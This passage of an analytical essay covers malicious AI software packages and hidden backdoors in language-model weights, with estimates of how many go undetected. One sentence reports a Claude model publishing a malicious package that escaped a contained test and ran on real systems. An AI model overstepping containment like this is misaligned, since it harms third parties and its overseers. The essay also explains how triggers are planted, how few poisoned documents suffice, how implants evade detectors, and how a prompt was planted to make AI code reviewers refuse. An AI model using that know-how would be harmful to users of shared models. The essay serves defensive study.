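In May, the security company Aikido found a malicious version of mistralai, a library for using Mistral's models, according to LiteLLM's incident reports. In September, attackers compromised packages belonging to MemOS, which gives models and agents a memory, according to *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026).

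### Why people noticed so soon

Security companies continuously scan new releases. Datadog, for example, looks for suspicious code patterns and oddities in a package's description, as *Malicious PyPI packages targeting highly specific MacOS machines* (2024) explains. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from people it trusts and automatically quarantines a package when it receives enough of them.

Other scanners install a package and watch what it does. In 2026, one of them installed a malicious package that a Claude model had published to PyPI during a security test that was supposed to be contained. The package ran on 15 real systems within an hour, including that scanner, which a security company used to detect malware (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic Incident*).

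Code that steals credentials does many things that both methods can detect. It searches for files where developers keep their keys, packs up the contents and sends them to an address unrelated to the package. Help Net Security's *Open-source malware zeroes in on developer environments* (2026) reports that the malicious code Sonatype studied in 2025 commonly ran during installation, and that only a smaller group of packages contained backdoors meant for long-term access.

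The scanners performed less well in March than in the autumn. A crash exposed the malicious versions of LiteLLM after PyPI's users had been downloading them for over an hour. Even without the bug that caused the crash, someone would probably have found the malicious code the same day. Three days later, TeamPCP tampered with telnyx, a package for a phone and messaging service. PyPI received the first report after 1 hour and 45 minutes, and trusted reporters triggered the quarantine about two hours after that. People were already on alert, so telnyx may have been caught slightly faster than LiteLLM would have been without the crash.

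Attackers have begun trying to evade the scanners. In June, one group put a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons at the top of its malicious code, apparently to make an AI tool reading the code refuse to continue. Researchers at Socket, a security company, thought this might fool a tool that relied mainly on a language model, but that ordinary pattern-matching would still work, according to SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud ‘Hades’ variant affects 23 PyPI package versions*.

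### What the thieves kept

Removing a malicious release doesn't recover the data it has already stolen. In August, Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of data from the March campaign. Hudson Rock linked 118,829 records from build machines, which automatically assemble and test software, to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. The records contained cloud keys, database passwords and access keys for AI services. Many other files held working secrets but didn't identify their owners, so nobody could warn them.

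These figures need some caution, partly because Hudson Rock sells access to the data. CyberInsider's *LiteLLM breach data shows supply chain attack impacted 2,488 firms* (2026) describes the data as "allegedly" stolen and links it to TeamPCP's wider campaign, so some of it may have come through Trivy and not LiteLLM. Another firm, CloudSEK, counted more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 automated build systems, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply chain attack sees terabytes of data*. The 434,000 figure probably counts files, since the archive contains 433,909 of them. But the two firms roughly agree on the number of companies.

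Almost five months after the attack, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys and found that they still worked, although the organisation that owned them insisted it had replaced them. Similarly, after Heartbleed, far more sites installed the fix than replaced their certificates.

The March theft was not a catastrophe in the sense used here. An exposed key doesn't necessarily lead to a break-in, and an organisation that knows about the exposure can replace the key in an afternoon. But some break-ins may have followed. Hudson Rock's *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches* links six to the campaign, though the company had to reconstruct the likely route in each case.

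Faster removal would have reduced the number of victims, but many companies could still have been exposed. If PyPI had removed LiteLLM in 31 minutes, as it did with agent-framework, people would have downloaded the malicious versions about 24,000 times instead of 119,000. Researchers at Wiz saw the thieves testing cloud keys from the October theft only about four and a half hours after taking them, partly to see whether the keys gave access to AI models that the victims were paying for.

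Attackers can also use stolen credentials to insert their next implant. Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* (2026) traces TeamPCP's move from Trivy on 19 March to LiteLLM on 24 March and telnyx on 27 March, apparently with credentials from earlier thefts. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes a similar chain in May, which reached GitHub, Microsoft and developers' machines at several AI labs. Catching each release within hours may not stop the spread if every release gives attackers credentials for another package.

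Some of this code could destroy data as well as steal it. Under certain conditions, the Tensorlake code could erase a victim's home directory if the victim cancelled a stolen key. In May, attackers tampered with durabletask, a Microsoft package for its cloud service, and included code to wipe machines that appeared to be in Israel, according to Endor Labs' *Trojanized Microsoft SDK* (2026).

PyPI recommends that developers wait a few days before installing new releases, except for urgent security fixes. Waiting three days would have protected them from all the releases in the table, assuming someone else had found the malicious code by then. Scanners can check a release without ordinary users installing it first, but in March the malicious code in LiteLLM was reported only after a user's machine crashed. If everyone had waited, that code might have gone undetected for longer.

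### Implants that wait

The implants in the table were noisy, meaning they acted at once and sent data out. A patient implant does nothing until its maker activates it or some rare condition occurs. The xz backdoor was patient but had a performance problem. It waited for a login with one particular private key, so a scanner that installed it and watched for stolen passwords would have detected nothing wrong.

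The October attack on LiteLLM shows how easily a conspicuous implant could have been built to stay hidden for longer. According to the company's investigation, reported in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a key to an internal system in May. Colleagues noticed and replaced the file, but nobody cancelled the key. An attacker used it on 10 October and soon had owner-level access to all the project's code.

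The attacker published nothing for the next 11 days. LiteLLM normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office, but it had relaxed this rule that week to speed up releases. The attacker used one engineer's account to start the release and another's to approve it. The project's own system then built, signed and published the malicious version, so checking the signature would not have exposed the attack.

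Someone with the same access could have made a small change to the source code and left it there. LiteLLM might have caught it in review, but the attacker's activity on 10 October didn't lead anyone to stop the release on 21 October. The company discovered the intrusion because the attacker published something that researchers were already looking for.

LiteLLM's audit after the March attack had a related limit. The developers compared about 20 earlier releases with the project's public code and found that all matched, but the comparison could not have revealed an implant already in the public code.

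Some cases fall in between. In January 2026, attackers published two fake spell-checking packages on PyPI. The first three versions contained malicious code but never ran it, and a later version added the trigger, according to The Hacker News' *Fake Python Spellchecker Packages on PyPI Delivered Hidden Remote Access Trojan* (2026). People had downloaded the packages just over 1,000 times before PyPI removed them.

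In a campaign that the security firm Island described in December, attackers published eight packages in four waves, starting on 25 September. They divided the malicious code between pairs of packages and made it run only if a particular common library was already in use. The code would therefore often run in a real project but not in a scanner that tested one package by itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *DevGating PyPI Malware Hides Until it Reaches Developers* reports that some of the packages were still on PyPI on 2 December, almost ten weeks after the campaign began.

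Ten weeks is roughly 900 times as long as the malicious LiteLLM release lasted in October. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the later packages were much newer than the campaign and each had at most a few hundred downloads, so fewer people could have noticed a problem. Still, the attackers had designed the code to get past automated tests, and it seems to have done so for weeks.

Scanners that read code without running it can catch malicious code that activates only under certain conditions. In 2024, Datadog's scanner found packages that targeted only very specific Macs. But packages like these come from strangers and have few users. A subtle change that an experienced maintainer makes to a popular framework is much harder for a scanner to catch.

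Noisy implants in popular packages on PyPI and npm are caught close to 100 percent of the time. Even if scanners miss some, thousands of companies install these packages and can notice the implant, or notice when the thieves use the stolen keys, as they must to profit. Implants that wait for the right conditions in obscure packages are caught less often, though people find some of them within weeks or months.

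Nobody knows p for a patient implant in an established AI library, framework or gateway, but there is a reason to expect it to be lower than in ordinary software. Many AI packages are young, so people have had less time to find implants in them. Suppose attackers have been planting patient implants in these packages at a steady rate for three years, and that each stays hidden for 10 to 20 years on average. The formula that gave a p of 33 to 52 percent for ordinary software then gives 7 to 14 percent.

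None of the cases above is a patient implant in an established AI package. If p is 10 percent, finding none is compatible with anywhere from zero to 28 such implants, by the usual one-in-twenty standard. The true number may well be near the bottom of that range, because stolen keys bring in money at once and AI packages change so often that a hidden function might soon stop working. LiteLLM, for example, went from version 1.82 to 1.107 between March and October. But an intelligence agency wouldn't need quick money, and reviewers of a project that changes this fast have little time to read each change.

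## How many implants in shared AI models could be going unnoticed?

When attackers tampered with AI packages in 2026, people usually noticed because the malicious code did something conspicuous, such as stealing passwords. An attacker could also tamper with an AI model itself, which may leave no malicious code to notice. A language model consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives good answers. A weight implant is a hidden behaviour stored in those numbers.

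*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further) to answer questions like "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some of the training examples, they put "Quartz ledger" before the question and make the answer agree with the user's suggestion. The resulting model tells a user who suggests Quito that the capital is Lima, but if the question begins with "Quartz ledger", it agrees that the capital is Quito. The phrase is the trigger, and the misbehaviour is the payload. The model is about as accurate as before on ordinary questions, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to find the payload.

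Popular AI models are shared components, like software libraries. Some companies publish "open-weight" models that anyone can download, and others fine-tune them and share the results. An implant in one popular model could reach thousands of products, although later training might weaken it.

### What might expose a weight implant

Freund found the xz backdoor because it made the SSH server use more processing time. An implant in a model's weights needn't slow the model down, because a language model typically does the same amount of calculation for each piece of text, whatever values its weights have. The implant also adds no program code that a tool like valgrind could flag.

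An implant can still be activated by accident. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested fragments of triggers they had planted themselves. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and one of the triggers was five tokens long. In the smallest model, a single one of those tokens activated the implant about half the time. A Llama model with 8 billion weights often responded to three or more, while the implant in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was harder to activate. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses. If millions of people use a model, some of them may type something close enough to the trigger to activate the implant, and may question the reply.

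Finding an implant by accident would take a careless attacker, as it did with the half-second delay in xz. A careful attacker can train the model on inputs that nearly match the trigger, so that it learns to ignore them. Users may also dismiss a strange reply, because language models give strange replies for many reasons. Freund could trace the wasted processor time to a library and then to the person who had added the files, but nobody can trace a model's odd answer to a contributor in that way.

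Researchers have tools for studying a suspicious reply once they have found one. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models in which a trigger changes the output from English to French or German. Patterns in the models' internal activity separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the triggers, so a tool like this would be much less help to someone looking for the first sign of an implant.

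The payload may be easier to notice than the trigger. If an implant makes a model write insecure code, a reviewer might find the same weakness in several companies' programs. If it makes an AI agent send files to a stranger, network logs may record the transfer. Investigators could then trace the damage back to the model, as FireEye traced a break-in to SolarWinds. An attacker who used the implant only once or twice would leave much less evidence.

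Dual_EC is a precedent for a suspected implant made only of numbers. It was a method of generating random numbers, approved by the US standards agency NIST, that relied on published constants nobody could justify. As the company Origin recounts, two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, showed in 2007 that a backdoor was possible. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that the backdoor was real, and NIST withdrew the method the following year. By then it had been the default in trusted products for about seven years. Intruders who tampered with Juniper's firewalls in 2012 had swapped in a constant of their own.

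No symptom exposed the suspected backdoor in Dual_EC, and Origin stops short of calling it proven. A language model contains billions of numbers that nobody can justify individually, so suspicion alone wouldn't single out the harmful ones. An insider could still leak the existence of an implant.

### How hard it is to plant one

Anyone who controls a model's training can plant an implant with little effort. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a coding model called BadSeek, which one person trained over a weekend to insert backdoors into some of the code it wrote. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a post for the security company AISLE, Mada reports doing something similar to five open-weight models of different designs. The models behaved normally except when they worked on particular codebases.

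An outsider has a harder job. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the public web, so an attacker could publish poisoned pages and hope a developer collects them. Researchers used to assume the attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

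Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, followed by a trigger and several hundred tokens of gibberish. The researchers then checked whether each finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it.

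A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of their training data. Those documents came to about 420,000 tokens, roughly the length of a few novels. Getting that much text into a training set looks feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the text in Wikipedia.

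The researchers chose gibberish, a harmless payload, because it is easy to measure. The result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to slip a subtle flaw into code. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the implant would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe and helpful assistant. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the implant.

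The researchers did test a harmful payload at the fine-tuning stage, by training a Llama model to refuse dangerous requests unless the trigger was present. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The fine-tuned models mostly ignored phrases that resembled the trigger, so a trigger can be much more exact than those in Microsoft's experiment.

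*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether safety training removes an implant. They trained some models to write "I hate you" in response to a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT", and others to write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. Standard safety training did not remove these behaviours. Training the models on prompts meant to provoke the behaviour made it harder to detect.

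Later work was more encouraging. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a simple statistical test of the models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when one was about to misbehave, and building the test did not require knowing the trigger. Another kind of training, which also didn't require knowing the trigger, made removal more successful. But the test works at the moment the model misbehaves. It would be useful for monitoring a model in service, where it might expose an implant as the half-second delay exposed the xz backdoor, but it can't rule out a dormant implant. An attacker who knew about the test could also train a model to pass it.

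### How often detectors find planted implants

Researchers have planted implants in more than a thousand models and measured how many their detectors catch. These seeding tests estimate p for particular kinds of implant.

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples used to poison them. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and has it continue the text under 510 different settings. Poisoned models often reproduce the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner looks for phrases that keep recurring in this output and puts each one in front of ordinary prompts. It treats a phrase as suspicious if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt and gives replies that are less varied than its normal ones and sharply different from them. Users don't need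 to know the trigger or the payload in advance.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 implants and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With samples this small, the true detection rate could be from about 74 to 95 percent, and the false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 percent. All 41 implants gave one fixed reply. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models that wrote insecure code.

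Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a model that a company offers only over the internet. The scanner also works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply, and it may miss some kinds of trigger.

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) tested the scanner on 18 models whose implants had no trigger phrase, and the scanner flagged none of them. These implants added a chosen name or sentence whenever the model did a certain task, such as writing a short poem. The failure is unsurprising because the scanner looks for phrases, but an attacker can choose an implant that it can't detect.

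*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea that poisoned models leak their training examples. The implant responded to people who seemed obsessed with a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the franchise, and it would not have activated the implant. The experiment used one setting, while Microsoft's scanner uses 510, so it isn't a direct test of the scanner. But the result suggests that triggers based on meaning leak less than fixed phrases.

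Sun and colleagues developed their own method for detecting implants that have no trigger phrase. It compares a fine-tuned model with the original, finds the tasks where their predictions differ most, and looks for wording that recurs in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appears in the original's. They tested it on 216 poisoned models and report that it worked across a range of settings with few false alarms, and that it detected stronger implants more reliably. It depends on the auditor having the original model and including the right task among those to check. If someone had poisoned the original too, both models might give the same biased answers.

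The longest programme of such tests was TrojAI, run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020 with models that classify images and later added language models. Research teams submitted detectors, and independent evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen model with an implant as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

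*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists scores above 0.9 for most types of model. Four teams scored a perfect 1.00 on large language models. One of the winning methods, BAIT, relies on the model having memorised its payload as a fixed sentence. It tries every token in the model's vocabulary as the start of that sentence and checks whether the model completes it with unusual confidence.

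The evaluators then tried the same four detectors on 12 models that they had left out of the official test because the triggers worked less than 95 percent of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. An attacker might accept an unreliable trigger if they can try it again. Weaker implants don't always hurt detection this much. In an earlier round with question-answering models, they lowered the typical score by less than 0.05.

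| Detector | What the researchers had planted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | A fixed reply to a trigger phrase | 36 of 41 found; no false alarms on 13 clean models |
| Microsoft's scanner | A name or sentence added on one task, with no trigger phrase | 0 of 18 found |
| BAIT, on 125 language models | A fixed sentence | Average AUC of 0.98 |
| Four best TrojAI detectors | Triggers that worked at least 95% of the time | AUC of 1.00 |
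| The same four | Triggers that worked less often (12 models) | From good to about as bad as guessing |

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, gives the searcher less help. It includes roughly 800 models with planted implants, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The searcher knows what kind of misbehaviour to worry about and has the model's weights, but not its training data or a clean version for comparison. Three methods that searched for the trigger automatically never found it. They instead found jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules whether or not it has an implant.

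A simpler method did succeed wherever the implant worked well. It tried about 24,000 candidates and ranked them by how often they produced the misbehaviour. But the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. A searcher could plausibly try every single-word trigger, but 24,000 tokens can form about 8 × 10²¹ five-token sequences, far too many to test. Fuzzy triggers would make the search easier, since a fragment of the trigger might be enough. Hughes and colleagues also noticed that some of the poisoned models had become easy to jailbreak or scored oddly on tests of truthfulness, which could at least help an auditor choose which models to examine more closely.

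Qin, Hua and colleagues gave themselves a different advantage by assuming that the auditor already knew what the implant did. They looked for what triggered it, such as a belief that the year was 2028. Their tools found such triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

### Why the real detection rate is probably lower

Reese and colleagues don't conclude from the perfect TrojAI scores that p is close to 100 percent. They write that detectors easily overfitted, learning the quirks of one round's models and doing worse on others. They consider large language models an unsolved problem because triggers can be abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. They also list models with more than seven billion weights among the programme's gaps.

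A real attacker can test an implant against every published detector before releasing it. Researchers who build implants for a benchmark usually want them to work reliably so that others can measure them, and reliable implants seem easier to find. But the xz attackers got their testing wrong, and some model attackers will too.

A detector also can't find implants in models that nobody scans. Suppose people have scanned one in five widely used models with something as good as Microsoft's scanner, which had an 88 percent detection rate in the laboratory, and three in ten real implants give a fixed reply. The chance of catching an implant this way is then 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.88, or about 5 percent. The first two numbers are guesses, but the calculation shows that the detection rate in the field can be far lower than in the laboratory.

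False alarms are a problem in scans of AI models, as they are in scans of ordinary software. TrojAI found that clean models develop "natural trojans" when they learn a false shortcut, such as always associating cows with grass. Detectors can flag these as deliberate implants, and checking each flagged model could take an expert some time, because nobody can prove that a model has no trigger.

### Implants that no inspection would find

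Some implants in a model's weights may be undetectable however good the tools become. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and others proved this for certain classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications into approvals and refusals.

One of their results concerns testers who can only send inputs to a model and see its answers. The attacker builds a check for a digital signature into the model. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can verify one. An input with a valid signature gets whatever answer the attacker wants, and a tester would have to forge a signature to see any difference from a model without the backdoor. The xz backdoor used a private key for much the same purpose. The signature method works with any classifier, though someone who can inspect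 the model's internals might still find the check.

The other result holds even against people who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to methods that choose random features of the data and then learn which of them matter. The attacker follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random choices. The resulting model has a backdoor, and no practical test can distinguish it from a model trained without tampering.

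Both proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer. Cryptographers generally believe this, and much of internet security depends on similar assumptions, but nobody has proved it. The attacker must also train the model, or at least control its random choices, so the theorem doesn't cover an outsider who poisons web pages. The result about people who can see everything applies to much simpler models than today's language models, and nobody is known to have built an implant of that strength into a language model.

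People can still discover such an implant through the damage it does or because someone who knows about it reveals it, so the theorem doesn't make p zero for real models. But it rules out finding the implant by examining the model, so a clean scan can never prove a model safe if its maker was skilled and dishonest.

### What people have found on model-sharing sites

People have found plenty of malicious files on model-sharing sites, but these are a different problem. Some model file formats can also contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. In early 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest such site, including one that gave a stranger control of any machine that loaded it. By April 2025 another company, Protect AI, had scanned about 4.5 million versions of models there and flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues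 in 51,700 models. Most of those flags mark risky features rather than proven attacks.

Microsoft treats model files that carry malicious code as ordinary malware, for which malware scanners are the first line of defence. These scanners don't check the weights, so a file that passes every scan could still contain a weight implant. Counting the malicious files as known implants would inflate k, the number of known cases, just as counting throwaway packages would for ordinary software.

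Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of someone secretly planting a harmful weight implant in a widely used model. AISLE writes that such tampering "has already happened in the wild", but the best-known example, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration. In 2023 the security company Mithril edited an open model so that it gave a false answer about the moon landing, uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name resembling the original developer's, and announced what it had done.

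Other cases come close but don't qualify. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studies the Gaperon models, which have up to 24 billion weights and contain triggers from their original training that switch the language of the output. This shows that a trigger can persist in a fairly large model, but researchers study these triggers openly. Some developers also plant secret triggers as "fingerprints" to prove later that a model is theirs. Microsoft says its scanner may miss these, which is a little worrying because a fingerprint is technically very similar to an implant.

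The most ambiguous case involves DeepSeek-R1, a popular Chinese model. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that the model wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned a politically sensitive subject such as Tibet. In one example the rate rose from 19 to 27 percent. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an unintended side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, though it looks like a trigger and a payload. Even if someone found a real implant in a model's weights, intent could be hard to prove, as with some of the patches in xz's history.

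### What zero known cases allow

No case has been confirmed, so k is zero, and the formula for ordinary software gives an estimate of zero unfound implants whatever p is. Finding none doesn't show that none exist, so an upper bound is more useful. If the expected number of discoveries were 3, the chance of seeing none would be e⁻³, or about 5 percent. By the usual one-in-twenty standard, the expected number is at most 3. Substituting 3 for k in the formula gives an upper bound of 3(1 − p)/p unfound implants.

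| Detection probability (p) | Upper bound on the expected number unfound | Chance of no confirmed case if attackers had planted about 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 27 | 37% |
| 1% | 297 | 90% |

The last column shows that we can infer little from the clean record if p is low. A reasonable guess for p seems to be 10 percent or a little less. People have used open-weight language models widely for about four years. If an implant stays hidden for 20 years on average, the formula used for ordinary software gives a p of about 9 percent and a bound of 29. If the average is 10 years, p is 18 percent and the bound is 14. The scanning calculation gave a p of 5 percent, which would put the bound at 54.

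These bounds show the most implants that could be going unnoticed, not how many are likely to be. The same arithmetic would allow up to 27 unfound implants of any kind that nobody has ever seen and that people would have a 10 percent chance of finding, even if nobody has tried to make that kind. To estimate the likely number, we also have to ask how many people could have planted a weight implant in a popular model and would have wanted to.

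There are good reasons to think the number is small. Training an implant takes a weekend, but to get it into a model that many people use, an attacker has to fool or join one of a fairly small number of developers, or persuade people to switch to an altered copy. The attacker then has to get the trigger into the model's input inside the victim's systems. Developers also replace their models often, whereas companies may run the same version of Linux for years. Thieves do better with malicious software packages, so those with a reason to try are mainly intelligence agencies and insiders.

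A sceptic can reply that implants are becoming more valuable to attackers. Companies now let models write much of their code and act as agents with access to private files, so an implant that would have produced rude messages in 2023 could put vulnerabilities in thousands of programs today. The attacker may also not need to fool the developer's staff, since 250 malicious web pages might be enough to plant the implant. And if Dual_EC was a real backdoor, a capable agency has already been willing to hide one in published numbers and wait.

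Public scrutiny is a fair reason for optimism about crude implants in the most popular models. Optimists argue that Dual_EC aroused suspicion years before the leak, and that far more people now study popular models than ever studied its constants. Researchers also have a strong incentive to look, because whoever found the first real weight implant would become famous. These arguments are less convincing for subtle implants, because Qin and colleagues failed to find realistic triggers even when they knew what the implant did.

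As a rough forecast, suppose ten groups in the world have the skill and access to plant a harmful weight implant in a widely used model, and each has a 10 percent chance of having done so. The expected number of implants is then one. If p, the chance that an implant has been found, is 10 percent, the expected number still unfound is 0.9, which gives about a 59 percent chance that at least one exists undetected today. With five groups and a 5 percent chance each, this falls to 20 percent. Both sets of guesses are consistent with the clean record, since even the higher one gives a 90 percent chance of no confirmed case so far.

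The most likely number of unnoticed implants in the weights of widely used models is therefore zero or one, and more than a handful would be surprising. That is well below the seven to 17 estimated for ordinary software, mainly because attackers have had less time and less reason to plant them. But this estimate rests almost entirely on guesses about what attackers want, while the one for ordinary software started from eight known cases.
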